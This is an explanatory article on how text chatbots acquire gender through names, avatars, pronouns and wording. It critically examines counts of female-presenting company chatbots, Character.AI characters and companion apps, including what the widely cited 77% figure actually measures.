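# Gender in the Design of Text Chatbots: Names, Avatars and Developers' Choices

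## How a text chatbot comes to have a gender

A text chatbot is a program that converses with people in writing. Some chatbots follow scripts their developers wrote in advance. Others generate replies with a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Software has no sex, but people often call a particular chatbot "she" or "he" because of its gender cues. These are design features, such as a name, face, pronoun or job title, that lead people to see a chatbot as female or male. A female-presenting chatbot is one whose cues most people read as female, regardless of what it says about its own gender.

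The first chatbot, ELIZA, got its woman's name from a literary reference. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program between 1964 and 1966 and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, named it after Eliza Doolittle, the working-class heroine of George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, who learns to speak with an upper-class accent. In *ELIZA*, his 1966 paper on the program, Weizenbaum explained that he chose the name because users could improve the program's language little by little, as a teacher improves a pupil's.

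Chatbots now do several jobs. Customer service chatbots answer questions about a company's products, orders or accounts, usually on its website or in a messaging app. General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, take on almost any written task, from drafting a letter to fixing code. Companion chatbots talk with users as a friend or partner would. On character platforms, such as Character.AI, users write chatbot characters for themselves and others. A character opens the chat with a greeting, which may also give the user a role. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) includes "friend" and "a new student" as examples of these roles.

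A companion or character chatbot usually gets its gender as part of a persona, the character a developer writes for it, which may also include a name, an age, a backstory and a manner of speaking. Pradhan and Lazar (2021), in *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?*, give the example of XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion chatbot for China, whose persona is an 18-year-old girl, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. A customer service chatbot may have much less of a persona, sometimes only a name and a picture.

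### The cues, one at a time

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. The plainest version is named Account Help, has the bank's logo as its picture, is referred to as "it" in its description, and answers in short, flat sentences. The bank can change any one of these features without changing the others.

**Name.** If a bank renames its chatbot Sofia, most customers will probably take it for female before it writes anything. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot had either the name "bot#156" or the name "David", either a computer image or a photograph of a person, and either a machine-like or a human-like way of writing. Testing all eight combinations let the researchers separate the effect of the name from the effects of the picture and the tone. However, the design cannot separate humanness from gender, because "David" sounds both more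 human and more male than "bot#156". Most first names would pose the same problem.

**Avatar.** The avatar is the picture that represents the chatbot on screen. If the chatbot gets its old name, Account Help, back and a photograph of a smiling woman replaces its logo, it presents as female again, though a customer who doesn't look at the corner of the chat window may not notice.

A bank could keep its logo and still give its chatbot a gender by changing the pronoun in one line on its website, from "It can help you with your account" to "She can help you with your account". Names, avatars and the pronouns in descriptions are the three cues that software can look for in bulk, as researchers did for 1,375 chatbots on the directory chatbots.org.

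A chatbot can talk about itself in English without revealing a gender, because "I" has none, but in some other languages, verb forms can show the speaker's gender. For *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues built a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about menstrual health for young women in Pakistan, partly in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in the Latin alphabet. Although they gave the chatbot no gender, in one conversation it referred to itself with "karungi", the feminine form of "I will do". The user had hesitated to ask personal questions because she did not know whether she was talking to a man or a woman, and she went ahead once she took the chatbot for a woman. Of the 13 women who used it for two weeks, several others described it as a machine, a robot or simply AI, so feminine verb forms did not lead everyone to see it as a woman.

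**Job title.** The bank's chatbot could plausibly be called a "personal assistant" or an "investment strategist", and many readers will picture a woman for the first and a man for the second. Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, argue that social roles and tasks are themselves cues from which people infer qualities such as competence or kindness. They think it reasonable to suppose that people make the same inferences when a machine takes the job, but they base this on how people treat each other, not on a test with chatbots.

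**Writing style.** Wording can suggest a gender even if the name, logo, pronoun and title of Account Help stay the same. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tested this in *A Cracked Mirror* with 1,060 adults in the United States. Each participant had five three-minute text conversations with a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Before each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to write in one of seven ways, from "very masculine" (0) through "neither masculine nor feminine" (3) to "very feminine" (6), without defining the terms. The participant then rated the chatbot on the same scale.

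Average ratings followed the instructions but stayed closer to the middle of the scale than its end labels. Chatbots with feminine instructions wrote longer messages containing "aww" and "sweetie", while those with masculine instructions were terse. Chatbots with masculine instructions came across as more masculine when they chatted about sports than when they chatted about relationships. One participant rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, like "my husband or brother". Chatbots instructed to be "neither" had an average rating of 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint.

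All the participants knew they were chatting with AI, but they still read gender into the wording. They also knew their task was to rate gender, so the experiment shows what people can find in a writing style when asked to look for gender. It doesn't show how often a bank's customers would look for it unprompted.

A bank that gives its chatbot the name Sofia and a woman's face also has to decide how the chatbot will reply when a customer eventually asks, "Are you a woman?" It could say yes, make a joke, or explain that it is a program. *Are Female Chatbots More Empathic?* (Jung and Bozzon, 2023) reports that ChatGPT described itself as a language model with no biological characteristics. That answer fit the rest of ChatGPT's design, which had an abstract logo and a name that is not a person's. The same answer from Sofia would contradict the chatbot's name and face. Sofia would still be female-presenting,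 and customers who never asked would not see the answer.

### Explicit, implicit, neutral, ambiguous

Names, pronouns and avatars are explicit gender cues. *Gender Perceptions in chatbots* (Prakash, 2024) contrasts them with less explicit cues in the conversation itself, such as intensifiers ("so", "really"). Job titles, topics and tone are also implicit cues. The difference matters when judging what a developer intended, because somebody at the bank has to pick the name Sofia, whereas a language model can produce "sweetie" or "karungi" without anybody at the bank having thought about gender.

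A developer who does not want a male or female chatbot can make it gender-neutral or gender-ambiguous. Gender-neutral design leaves out gender cues, using a logo instead of a face and an invented name instead of a human one, as ChatGPT does. Gender-ambiguous design keeps the chatbot human-like but gives it cues that do not clearly fit a man or a woman, such as a drawn face whose gender viewers cannot readily identify. The poster *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?* describes an online experiment on a similar contrast, in which 1,064 people tried a working prototype of a banking chatbot with either a human-like or a non-human appearance and then reported what gender they saw in it. Their answers were needed because users may assign a gender to a chatbot even when its designer has removed the cues.

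### Why text differs from voice

Much of the public argument about gendered machines concerns voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which were also the focus of UNESCO's 2019 report on the subject. A voice assistant needs a voice, and Sutton, in *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, points out that listeners readily assign gender to a voice, which has none in itself. Engineers have tried to make this difficult. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, describes "Q", a Danish synthetic voice that its makers assembled from the speech of gender-fluid people and pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that people find hard to classify as male or female. Sutton objects that even such a voice achieves little if the assistant's other features remain gendered.

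A text chatbot needs no voice, and a bank can call its chatbot Account Help without giving it a human name, a face or the pronoun "she". Giving a text chatbot a woman's name and photograph is therefore more clearly a decision than giving a voice assistant a woman's voice, because the makers of a voice assistant would have to work to avoid a voice that suggests a gender. Developers don't control every cue, though, since grammar and the model's habits of phrasing can also suggest a gender.

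The difference between speech and text also limits how far chatbot developers can rely on experiments with voice. Jung and Bozzon note that users of voice interfaces rated androgynous designs poorly for likeability, trust and ease of use, but they warn against applying this directly to text, which very few researchers had studied. Their hypothesis in 2023 was that writing triggers weaker social reactions than speech, so users might not rate an androgynous text chatbot as poorly.

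### Why the cues might matter

The usual explanation for why people respond to a machine's gender comes from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford in the 1990s. Their theory is called "computers are social actors", or CASA, and Nass and colleagues wrote in 1996 that people follow the same social rules with computers as with each other. Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary reason. For nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain reacts to social signals automatically, even when they come from a machine that the person knows has no feelings. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which means giving human features to a machine or seeing human qualities in it, and which they regarded as conscious and effortful.

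The best-known demonstration that people treat computers socially is about politeness. A computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants then rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. People usually judge someone's work more kindly to that person's face, and the original 1994 study found the same pattern with the computer. Participants using the same machine gave an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 for those using the other machine, though each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups.

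Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat machines socially while the machines are new, and that the effect fades as they become ordinary. If so, it could fade for chatbots too. But Heyselaar concedes that participants today may assume all computers share data over the internet, and so may have been polite on both machines. The result also may not apply directly to Sofia, because the experiment followed the original in deliberately avoiding human touches. The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", while a chatbot with a name and a photograph that replies in full sentences gives people much more to react to. The result does count against the strong version of the theory, in which the reaction is automatic and does not fade with experience.

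Applied to gender, the theory predicts that people will bring their stereotypes about women and men to machines. In experiments by Nass and Reeves, according to a 1995 Stanford News release, people heard female computer voices as more nurturing than male ones but less effective at evaluating others' work. These judgements correspond roughly to warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (ability), which psychologists treat as the main dimensions on which people judge one another. The stereotype rates women higher on warmth and men higher on competence. If customers apply it to the bank's chatbot, the chatbot should seem friendlier as Sofia than as David, and perhaps less able, even if every reply is identical.

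Jung and Bozzon doubt that gender alone determines what people expect of a chatbot. They suggest that people may expect a chatbot in the character of a grandmother to be warm but not very competent, and one in the character of a teenage girl to be the reverse. They compare two Microsoft chatbots that users could take for young women. XiaoIce, which Microsoft presented as a "sympathetic ear", gathered millions of monthly users, while Tay, "AI with zero chill", attracted trolls and lasted 16 hours. The contrast gives their view some support, but Tay also learned from what strangers typed to it and was soon producing racist and misogynistic messages, which would probably have led to the shutdown of a chatbot of any gender.

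## Counts of chatbots on company websites

The claim that most commercial text chatbots are presented as women is based largely on one count, which Feine, Gnewuch, Morana and Maedche published in 2020. They examined the 1,375 chatbots in the chatbots.org directory because UNESCO's 2019 report had left text chatbots out of its analysis.

Using the directory entries, they checked each chatbot's name with two services that guess gender from a first name. Such a service typically holds a long list of names with the numbers of women and men who have each one. It would label the bank's Sofia as female and return no gender for Account Help. They checked the avatar with a face recognition service (they cite Microsoft's), which searches a picture for a face and estimates whether it is a woman's or a man's. A logo has no face, so it gets no gender. They searched the description for gendered pronouns,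 such as "she" or "his".

Using three cues helps because many chatbots have only one of them. If the bank called its chatbot Sofia but kept its logo as the avatar, the face service would detect no face, but the name services would still label the chatbot female.

Feine and colleagues concluded that most of the chatbots convey a gender, and that most have female names and female-looking avatars and are described as female. The pattern was clearest in customer service, sales and "branded conversations", in which a chatbot talks to people on behalf of a brand.

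### What the 77% is a percentage of

Later papers usually cite this result as a single number. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, put the share of female-presenting chatbots at more than 75%. Jung and Bozzon put it at around 77% and say that these chatbots were female "by default or an only option". That phrase fits a voice assistant with a settings menu better than a chatbot listed in a directory, so it is probably a loose paraphrase.

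Taken literally, Jung and Bozzon's sentence means 77% of all 1,375 chatbots, or about 1,060 of them. But software that looks for gender cues will find none in some chatbots, and researchers may leave those out of the total. If, for example, the software had found a gender for 800 chatbots and labelled 616 of them female, that would be 77% of the chatbots with a gender but only 45% of the directory.

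*Types of Embodiment*, a chapter of an online design study, reports a hand count of 1,074 avatars from the same directory, which helps decide between the two readings. The chapter probably dates from 2018 or soon after, since it treats a 2018 conference paper as recent. Of the avatars, 154 were only logos or text, and the other 920 showed a character: 729 humans, 114 animals or objects, and 77 robots. Among the humans, 531 looked like women, 187 looked like men, and 11 had too little detail to tell.

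The share of women therefore depends on which avatars are in the total:

| Total | Women in that total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All avatars | 531 of 1,074 | 49% |
| Avatars that show a character | 531 of 920 | 58% |
| Avatars that show a human | 531 of 729 | 73% |
| Human avatars that look like a woman or a man | 531 of 718 | 74% |

The chapter concludes that most chatbot representations are human females. Human females are a majority of the 920 characters but fall just short of a majority of all 1,074 avatars.

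These numbers make the literal reading of 77% look unlikely. For 77% of 1,074 chatbots to be female-presenting, 827 would have to be. If the directory had much the same mix of avatars when Feine and colleagues studied it, 531 chatbots had women's faces, so another 296 would have to be female-presenting. If the 187 chatbots with men's faces are excluded, 356 remain, represented by logos, animals, objects, robots or unclear figures. About 83% of those would need a woman's name or a "she" in the description.

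The 77% figure is most likely a share of only the chatbots in which the software found a gender. This is an inference from the hand count, where women make up a similar share, 74%, of the avatars with a recognisable gender.

The hand count also gives a rough range for the share of all chatbots in the directory that were female-presenting. The share was at least 49%, and probably higher because some chatbots have a woman's name but no woman's face. It is unlikely to have been above 83%, since 17% of the avatars showed men. So "three quarters of chatbots are female" is a fair description of chatbots with a gender, but an overstatement for all chatbots.

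In the hand count, 470 of the directory's 531 female avatars (about 88%) looked white, 29 were clearly meant to look Asian, and 32 had other or indeterminate features. Of all the avatars, logos included, 44% showed a white woman, two and a half times the number that showed a man of any colour.

*Types of Embodiment* offers two explanations but tests neither. Chatbots.org is an English-language directory, so companies may have made most of its avatars for North American or European customers. Alternatively, designers may have considered a white woman the most "neutral" choice or the best fit for customer support. If the first explanation is right, the 88% partly reflects the choice of directory, and the share could be much lower among chatbots made for India or Japan. Thirty-one of the women (6%) wore call centre headsets, which fits Zdenek's 2007 observation, quoted in the chapter, that vendors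 were giving women characters secretarial and support roles.

### Schnoebelen's count

An earlier analysis, which Tyler Schnoebelen published in 2016, seems to contradict all this. It covered more than 300 chatbots, assistants and AI characters from films. According to Baxter, McDonnell and McLoughlin (2018), in *Impact of Chatbot Gender on User's Stereotypical Perception and Satisfaction*, he inferred gender from names, avatars and pronouns, the same three cues that Feine and colleagues used later. Quartz's *It took (only) six years for bots to start ditching outdated gender stereotypes* reports that he found chatbots split between male, female and genderless identities, while other applications had stark gender divides.

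Much of the disagreement comes from how each count treats genderless chatbots. Schnoebelen gave them a category of their own. Sorting the hand-counted avatars from chatbots.org into the same three categories gives 49% female, 17% male and 33% neither. A writer could accurately say either that the directory is split between the three categories or that about three quarters of its gendered chatbots are female.

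The samples also differed. Schnoebelen's roughly 300 cases covered three categories, so they may have included only about a hundred chatbots. In a random sample of that size, chance alone can move a percentage by about ten points in either direction.

The film characters would also distort any total for the whole sample, because fictional AI is more often male. *A Default Gender?* (Sci-fi Interfaces, 2019) reports that Chris Noessel found about twice as many male as female characters among 327 AI characters in science fiction. Only the chatbot figures can therefore be compared with the directory counts.

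The dates do not easily explain the difference. In 2017, Quartz described new companies moving away from deferential, flirtatious female assistants towards a more even mix, or towards no human gender at all. One example was Kasisto's banking chatbot Kai, which presents itself openly as a machine. If that trend was real and lasted, later counts should have found fewer female chatbots, yet people cite the 2020 count for a large female majority. The trend would be consistent with the counts if the directory still held many chatbots from before the change, which is plausible for a list that grows over time.

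Quartz also describes a scheduling assistant, sold by the company x.ai, that is hard to classify in any count because customers could have it as either Amy or Andrew Ingram. It has no single gender if counted as one product, but adds one female and one male chatbot if counted as two. A directory that listed only Amy would record it as female.

### Fourteen well-known systems

In a third count, Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser classified 14 existing systems and found that 10 (71%) were female by default (*Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, 2020). This is close to the figure from Feine and colleagues, although the two groups of systems were very different.

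The 14 systems include six voice assistants (Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri, Cortana, Samsung's Bixby and the BBC's Beeb), four popular text chatbots (Mitsuku, XiaoIce, Replika and Alley) and three older, well-established ones (ELIZA, ALICE and Parry). These are famous systems and were not meant to represent the chatbots that customers meet on the websites of banks or shops. Because the group is so small, changing the label on one system moves the result by about seven percentage points.

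The count by Cercas Curry and colleagues is useful mainly for its classification rule, which assigned gender by a system's voice, avatar or name and ignored what the system said about itself. When asked "Are you a woman?", Siri said that it had no gender, but they classified it as female because of its name and voice. For Replika, whose users can change its avatar, they used the default version. Feine and colleagues also relied on design features rather than a chatbot's own answers.

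Only five of the 14 systems (36%) had a human-like avatar, so at least five of the ten female systems must have been labelled female because of a name or voice alone. A count of avatars would have missed them, which is another reason to treat the 49% in the hand count as a minimum.

Cercas Curry and colleagues then compared these systems with what people said they wanted. At an online workshop they held with the Royal Society of Edinburgh, 34 of the 72 attendees completed a form about their ideal voice assistant. Eleven wanted a robotic voice, nine a gender-neutral one, seven a female one and four a male one. About a fifth of respondents wanted a female voice, while 71% of the existing systems were female by default.

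That gap also depends on how the genderless option is counted. Twenty of the 34 people chose a robotic or gender-neutral voice. Of the 11 who chose a woman's or a man's voice, seven (64%) chose a woman's, which is not far from the share among existing systems. What people wanted differed from what companies offered mainly in whether the voice had a gender at all, though 11 people are far too few to be sure of this.

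The group was also unusual. In a questionnaire before the event, 72% of participants identified as female. At the workshop they heard two experts on gendered technology, one of whom had helped write UNESCO's report criticising female assistants. They filled in the form during or after the event, so their answers may reflect the talks as well as their earlier preferences. They were also choosing a voice, which a text chatbot does not have. The answers show that some people will ask for a genderless assistant when the question has just been framed that way for them, but they are weak evidence of what a bank's customers would choose.

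### Errors in names, faces and pronouns

Of these counts, only the one by Feine and colleagues used software to label a large number of chatbots, and each of its three steps can introduce errors.

A name service's results depend on where its list of names comes from. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so a service that ignores the country will misclassify some people named Andrea. Chatbot names are even harder to classify because companies often invent them or borrow them from unusual sources. Abercrombie and colleagues classify "Siri" as a female name because it is one in Scandinavia, but a list of common American names might not contain it. Amazon says it named Alexa after the ancient library of Alexandria, but a name service would label it female because Alexa is also a common woman's name.

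A chatbot can also seem gendered when its makers did not intend it to. The Spinoff's *Why must all our digital AI helpers be ladies?* (2025) describes Bella, an AI sheepdog that helps New Zealand farmers find information online. Bella's makers told the magazine that they had not meant to give it a gender, and that the name was short for Beef and Lamb Assistant. Software would still label Bella as female. That label would be correct for a study of what users encounter, but it would not be evidence that the makers decided to create a female character.

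A poster from HAW Kiel (2025), a German university of applied sciences, describes a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++. The programs classified every face as either a woman's or a man's. Buolamwini and Gebru compared the programs' accuracy by gender and skin colour, and found that they misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

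Such errors could not have changed the overall result in this directory. At most 61 of the 531 women in the hand count looked non-white. If a face service had mistaken 35% of those 61 for men, or about 21 avatars, the share of women among avatars with a recognisable gender would have dropped from 74% to 71%.

Drawings are probably a bigger source of error. The human avatars in the directory included photographs, flat drawings and three-dimensional models, but developers mostly build face-analysis services to work on photographs. When a service fails to find the face in a cartoon of a woman, the chatbot is grouped with those that use a logo. That inflates the number of chatbots that seem to have no gender. It also changes the share of women among the rest if companies draw women more or less often than men, and nobody has published figures on that.

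A pronoun search can pick up the wrong person. If a description says that a chatbot will connect a customer with an adviser "and her team", "her" refers to the adviser. The writer of a description may also have used "she" only because the chatbot had a woman's picture, in which case the results count one design decision twice. Agreement between the three cues is therefore weaker support than agreement between three independent sources would be.

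Errors like these are unlikely to have created the female majority. When a service mislabels women and men at the same rate, it makes a majority look smaller than it is. For example, if the true share of women is 74% and the service mislabels 10% of women as men and 10% of men as women, the measured share would be 74% × 0.9 + 26% × 0.1, or about 69%.

If the chatbots were really half female and half male, the software would have had to label 54% of the male ones as female, and none of the female ones as male, to get a result of 77% female. The hand count makes that even less likely, because it used human judgement instead of a face service and still gave 74%.

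Human judgement is also imperfect, because a person deciding whether a small drawing shows a woman has to rely on conventional signs such as long hair or lipstick. The designer who drew it has to rely on such signs too. The count recorded only 11 human avatars as unclear, which might mean that designers made gender obvious or that the person counting was willing to decide on little evidence.

Neither count involved asking users what they saw. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that Feine and colleagues did not study users' perceptions, and tried to do so themselves for voice assistants. They collected more than 39,000 reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns people used for each assistant. In posts on the Siri forum, 81% of these pronouns were "she" or "her".

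Google Assistant has a name with no gender, but its default voice was female. In reviews on Google's app store, 55% of the pronouns for the assistant were "it" and 37% were "she" or "her", which shows that one cue can lead many people to see a woman even when the name does not suggest one. A similar study of text chatbots could check whether people react the same way to a woman's name beside a logo.

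Abercrombie and colleagues write that up to 76.5% of users refer to Alexa as "her", but their figure is a percentage of pronouns, not of users, so a reviewer who writes "she" ten times counts ten times and one who writes only "Alexa" does not count.

### Which chatbots the directory leaves out

Even an accurate count of the chatbots listed on chatbots.org would cover only that directory. Quartz cites a VentureBeat figure of more than 30,000 branded chatbots launched in 2016. The 1,375 chatbots that Feine and colleagues studied equal less than 5% of that number and were not a random sample. A large company that wants publicity for a chatbot with a name and a face seems more likely to appear in a directory than a small shop with a plain "Chat with us" button. If so, chatbots with personas are overrepresented in the directory, and the share with a gender is probably too high. It is harder to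 say how this affects the balance between female and male chatbots.

An English-language directory will also tend to miss chatbots that companies built for customers who speak other languages. Conventions for names and pictures differ between countries, and so may the jobs that people associate with women. Neither count from the directory can show whether companies in countries such as Brazil or South Korea make the same choices.

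A directory also counts every chatbot equally, whether it has a few hundred conversations a year or talks to millions of people. The percentages therefore describe the chatbots that companies made, and the share of conversations with female-presenting ones could be much higher or lower.

The chatbots are also old. Feine and colleagues studied them in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, when a typical company chatbot followed scripts or matched a customer's question to a stored answer. Many companies have since rebuilt their chatbots around language models and may have changed the names and pictures at the same time. Some chatbots in the 2019 directory have surely disappeared.

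Nobody seems to have recounted company chatbots on a similar scale in 2025 or 2026. Repeating the original method exactly would be difficult, because Microsoft announced in 2022 that its face service would stop estimating gender. A new study would need another tool, or people, to classify the pictures, and that change alone would make its results slightly different.

The closest thing to recent evidence is a November 2025 article in The Spinoff about New Zealand. It names six female assistants or spokespeople: Josie at the bank ASB, Nola at the electronics retailer Noel Leeming, Koa at NZ Post, Liz at the phone company Skinny, Eden at the stadium Eden Park, and Bella the sheepdog. The only male one it names is Air New Zealand's Oscar.

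The six-to-one ratio is more lopsided than the directory's, but it comes from an article about why there were so many women, and the examples weren't drawn from a full list of New Zealand's chatbots. Some aren't text chatbots. Eden is a talking figure who appears in social media posts, and Liz is an advertising character modelled on a real customer. The article does show that companies were still giving new assistants women's names and faces in 2025.

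Counts go out of date as companies change their chatbots. Noel Leeming launched Nola in 2019 as a lifelike figure on a screen in a shop, and retired that version in 2025. Its chatbot was still called Nola when the article came out, but the company was reviewing the name as well.

The female majority in the directory was a finding about company chatbots in 2019, and it also may not extend to other kinds of chatbot. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that most of the Character.AI descriptions that mention gender include at least one male character.

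## Counts of assistants, companions and characters since ChatGPT

The directory counts cover company chatbots from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody has published a count of all the chatbots that run on large language models, but researchers, market analysts and one investor have counted particular kinds, and their results differ sharply. Most general assistants have no gender cue in their name or icon. Most characters on Character.AI are male, while most companion apps with a gendered name are female.

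### General assistants

The table gives the names and icons of nine general assistants that were in wide use in late 2026.

| Assistant | Maker | Name | Icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Technical term ("generative pre-trained transformer") | Abstract symbol |
| Claude | Anthropic | First name, usually a man's | Abstract symbol |
| Gemini | Google | Constellation, Latin for "twins" | Abstract symbol |
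| Copilot | Microsoft | Job title | Abstract symbol |
| Grok | xAI | Verb from a science fiction novel | Abstract symbol |
| Meta AI | Meta | Company name | Abstract symbol |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Company name | Whale |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Chinese for "bean-paste bun" | Cartoon of a young woman |
| Alice | Yandex | Woman's name | Abstract symbol |

Six of the nine have no cue that clearly suggests a woman or a man. Of these six, Copilot comes closest to having one, since most pilots are men, but the word now suggests helping the user more than flying. Claude is the only one of the nine with a man's name, though some French women have it too, such as Claude Pompidou, the wife of a president. Anthropic calls the chatbot "it".

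Yandex launched Alice in 2017 as a voice assistant for Russian speakers and kept the name when it moved the product to language models. Russian past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender, and Alice uses the feminine forms. Amazon also kept the name Alexa for the version it rebuilt on language models in 2025, which users can type to as well as talk to. Both companies chose these names before they adopted language models, so the names are better evidence of how companies named voice assistants in the 2010s than of how they name chatbots now. Doubao is a clearer exception because ByteDance launched it as a new product in 2023 and gave it a woman's face. It became one of the most popular chatbots in China.

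There are few general assistants, but many people use them. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) lists ChatGPT with more than 500 million downloads, Character.AI with more than 10 million, and the companion app Nomi.ai with more than 100,000. A count weighted by users would therefore consist mostly of chatbots with no gender in their name or icon, although users may still see a gender in the replies.

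A user can also give a general assistant a gender. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) notes that people can use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as companions. When someone asks ChatGPT to play a girlfriend, the user, not OpenAI, chooses the persona. Nobody outside the companies can count how often this happens.

### Characters that users write

On Character.AI, male characters far outnumber female ones. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected the text of 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025 and drew two English-language samples from it. The "popular" sample held the 1,468 characters with the most likes or messages, and the "general" sample held 1,000 characters chosen at random. The median popular character had about 29 million interactions, compared with 796 for the median general one.

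The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, extract any gender stated in each creator's description. They checked the model's answers against human answers for 149 chatbots. The first three rows below are their results. The last two show the shares recalculated with every description in the total, including those that state no gender.

| | Popular | General |
|---|---|---|
| States a gender | 88% | 76% |
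| At least one man, of those stating a gender | 87% | 79% |
| At least one woman, of those stating a gender | 17% | 24% |
| At least one man, of all descriptions | 77% | 60% |
| At least one woman, of all descriptions | 15% | 18% |

The shares for men and women add up to more than 100% in the second and third rows because one chatbot can contain several characters, such as a family or a school class. As with the 77% from chatbots.org, the share depends on which total is used. Men appear in 79% of the general descriptions that state a gender but in 60% of all general descriptions. With either total, men outnumber women by more than three to one in the general sample and by about five to one in the popular one.

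Many of these characters come from existing fiction, so their creators did not have to choose a gender. A chatbot of Ghost, a soldier in the video game *Call of Duty*, is male because Ghost is. But borrowed characters probably don't explain the whole male majority, because the popular sample has a larger share of men than the general sample but a smaller share of borrowed characters (39% versus 57%).

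Romance fits the numbers better. In the popular sample, 63% of the descriptions set up or hint at an intimate relationship with the user, compared with 51% in the general sample. The descriptions often cast the character as a boyfriend, a husband or a mafia boss. Two samples are too few to separate the effect of romance from that of fiction, and many characters involve both.

*A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI*, by Owen Lee and Kenneth Joseph, uses an earlier collection and also shows a male majority among the ten most used characters. Six are male characters from anime or video games, led by Scaramouche from *Genshin Impact* with 457 million chats. The only one with a woman's name is "Alice the Bully", with 259 million. The other three are a billionaire CEO, a psychologist and a narrator. Overall, 1.6% of the characters account for more than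 80% of all interactions.

Lee and Joseph studied 2.1 million English greetings to find out what role a greeting gives to the user, not to count male and female characters. If a greeting contained "you were a doctor", their software recorded "a doctor" as a description of the user. It also recorded descriptions of "he", "she", "they" and anyone the greeting named. The researchers then scored the phrases on a scale from man to woman and another from weak to strong, based on the cultural associations of the words.

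The phrases for users were more feminine and less powerful, on average, than those for everyone else. Users were "alone" or "pregnant", while other characters were "rude", "cold" or bullies. To check this, two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the task each read 300 greetings and compared the user with the other characters:

| The user seemed | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| More feminine | 33% |
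| Less feminine | 10% |
| Less powerful | 43% |
| More powerful | 17% |

For gender, the most common answer (57%) was "no difference" or "unclear". The pattern is real but appears in a minority of greetings. It is consistent with many of the site's creators writing a powerful man for a reader they imagine as a woman. The greetings do not show who replied.

Female characters on the site may still follow the old stereotype, even though they are outnumbered. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* cites a Charles University thesis in which David Laufer found that the site's male characters were commonly dominant, cold, high-status and possessive. The female ones were "caring" or "comforting", which is close to what the warmth stereotype predicts for the bank's Sofia.

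The bank picks one persona for all its customers, has to worry about its reputation, and wants the chatbot to seem helpful. A Character.AI user picks somebody they would like to talk to or write a story with, doesn't need to please anyone else, and can write a different character the next day. A male majority among these users' characters is therefore some evidence of what they enjoy, but not evidence that companies have stopped giving their own chatbots women's names.

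Both studies cover only English text collected before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. More than half of the site's users were 24 or younger, and a fifth of the popular descriptions were set in a school, so the mix of characters may have changed since the ban.

### Companion apps

Companion apps show the reverse pattern, at least in their names. The app-tracking firm Appfigures found 337 active companion apps that earned revenue in 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025). All Global News' *AI companion apps on track to pull in $120m in 2025* (2025) reports from the same data that 17% of active apps had "girlfriend" in their name and 4% had "boyfriend" or "fantasy".

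If both figures refer to the same 337 apps, about 57 had "girlfriend" in the name. At most 13 had "boyfriend", and probably fewer, because that figure also includes the fantasy apps. "Girlfriend" apps therefore outnumbered "boyfriend" apps by at least four to one. However, roughly four apps in five had none of these words in their names, so most companion apps were not girlfriend apps, judging by their names.

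A second count also skews female. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" in October 2025 and identified 489 apps that advertised social or romantic companions. They tried 30, ten from each of three levels of popularity. Eight of the 30 had gendered language in their names. Judging by the paper's list of apps, seven of these names suggest a woman, such as EVA AI Girlfriend and Virtual Girl, and one, My Virtual Boyfriend, suggests a man.

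Eight apps is a very small sample, but if developers were equally likely to choose either gender, a split of at least seven to one in favour of women would occur only about one time in 28. The search terms probably didn't cause the imbalance, since the researchers searched for girlfriends and boyfriends in the same way.

Brigham and colleagues sorted 29 of the 30 apps into two groups. In 16, users could create companions and share them publicly, as on Character.AI. In the other 13, they could not, and they usually interacted with one or a few companions. All eight apps with gendered names were in this second group. A platform with thousands of characters of both sexes has no reason to use a gendered name, as a company selling a single girlfriend might.

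Counting app names misses most male companions, because a woman may find an AI boyfriend on a platform whose name has no gender. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes an AI boyfriend inside the Chinese social app Soul, which a search for "boyfriend" in app names would not find. Qian argues in *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* that the two countries' companies have specialised in opposite directions. If that is right, counts of English-language app stores will overstate the share of female companions worldwide.

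PPC Land (2026) reports that Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, analysed the largest collection of listings, 4,346 companion listings in the two stores. The firm looked for words that were more common there than in listings for other AI apps. These included "girlfriend", "companion" and "virtual" in titles, and "she" and "her" in descriptions. Neither "boyfriend" nor "he" is among the words that PPC Land lists. The method finds words typical of companion listings but does not measure what share of descriptions contain "she".

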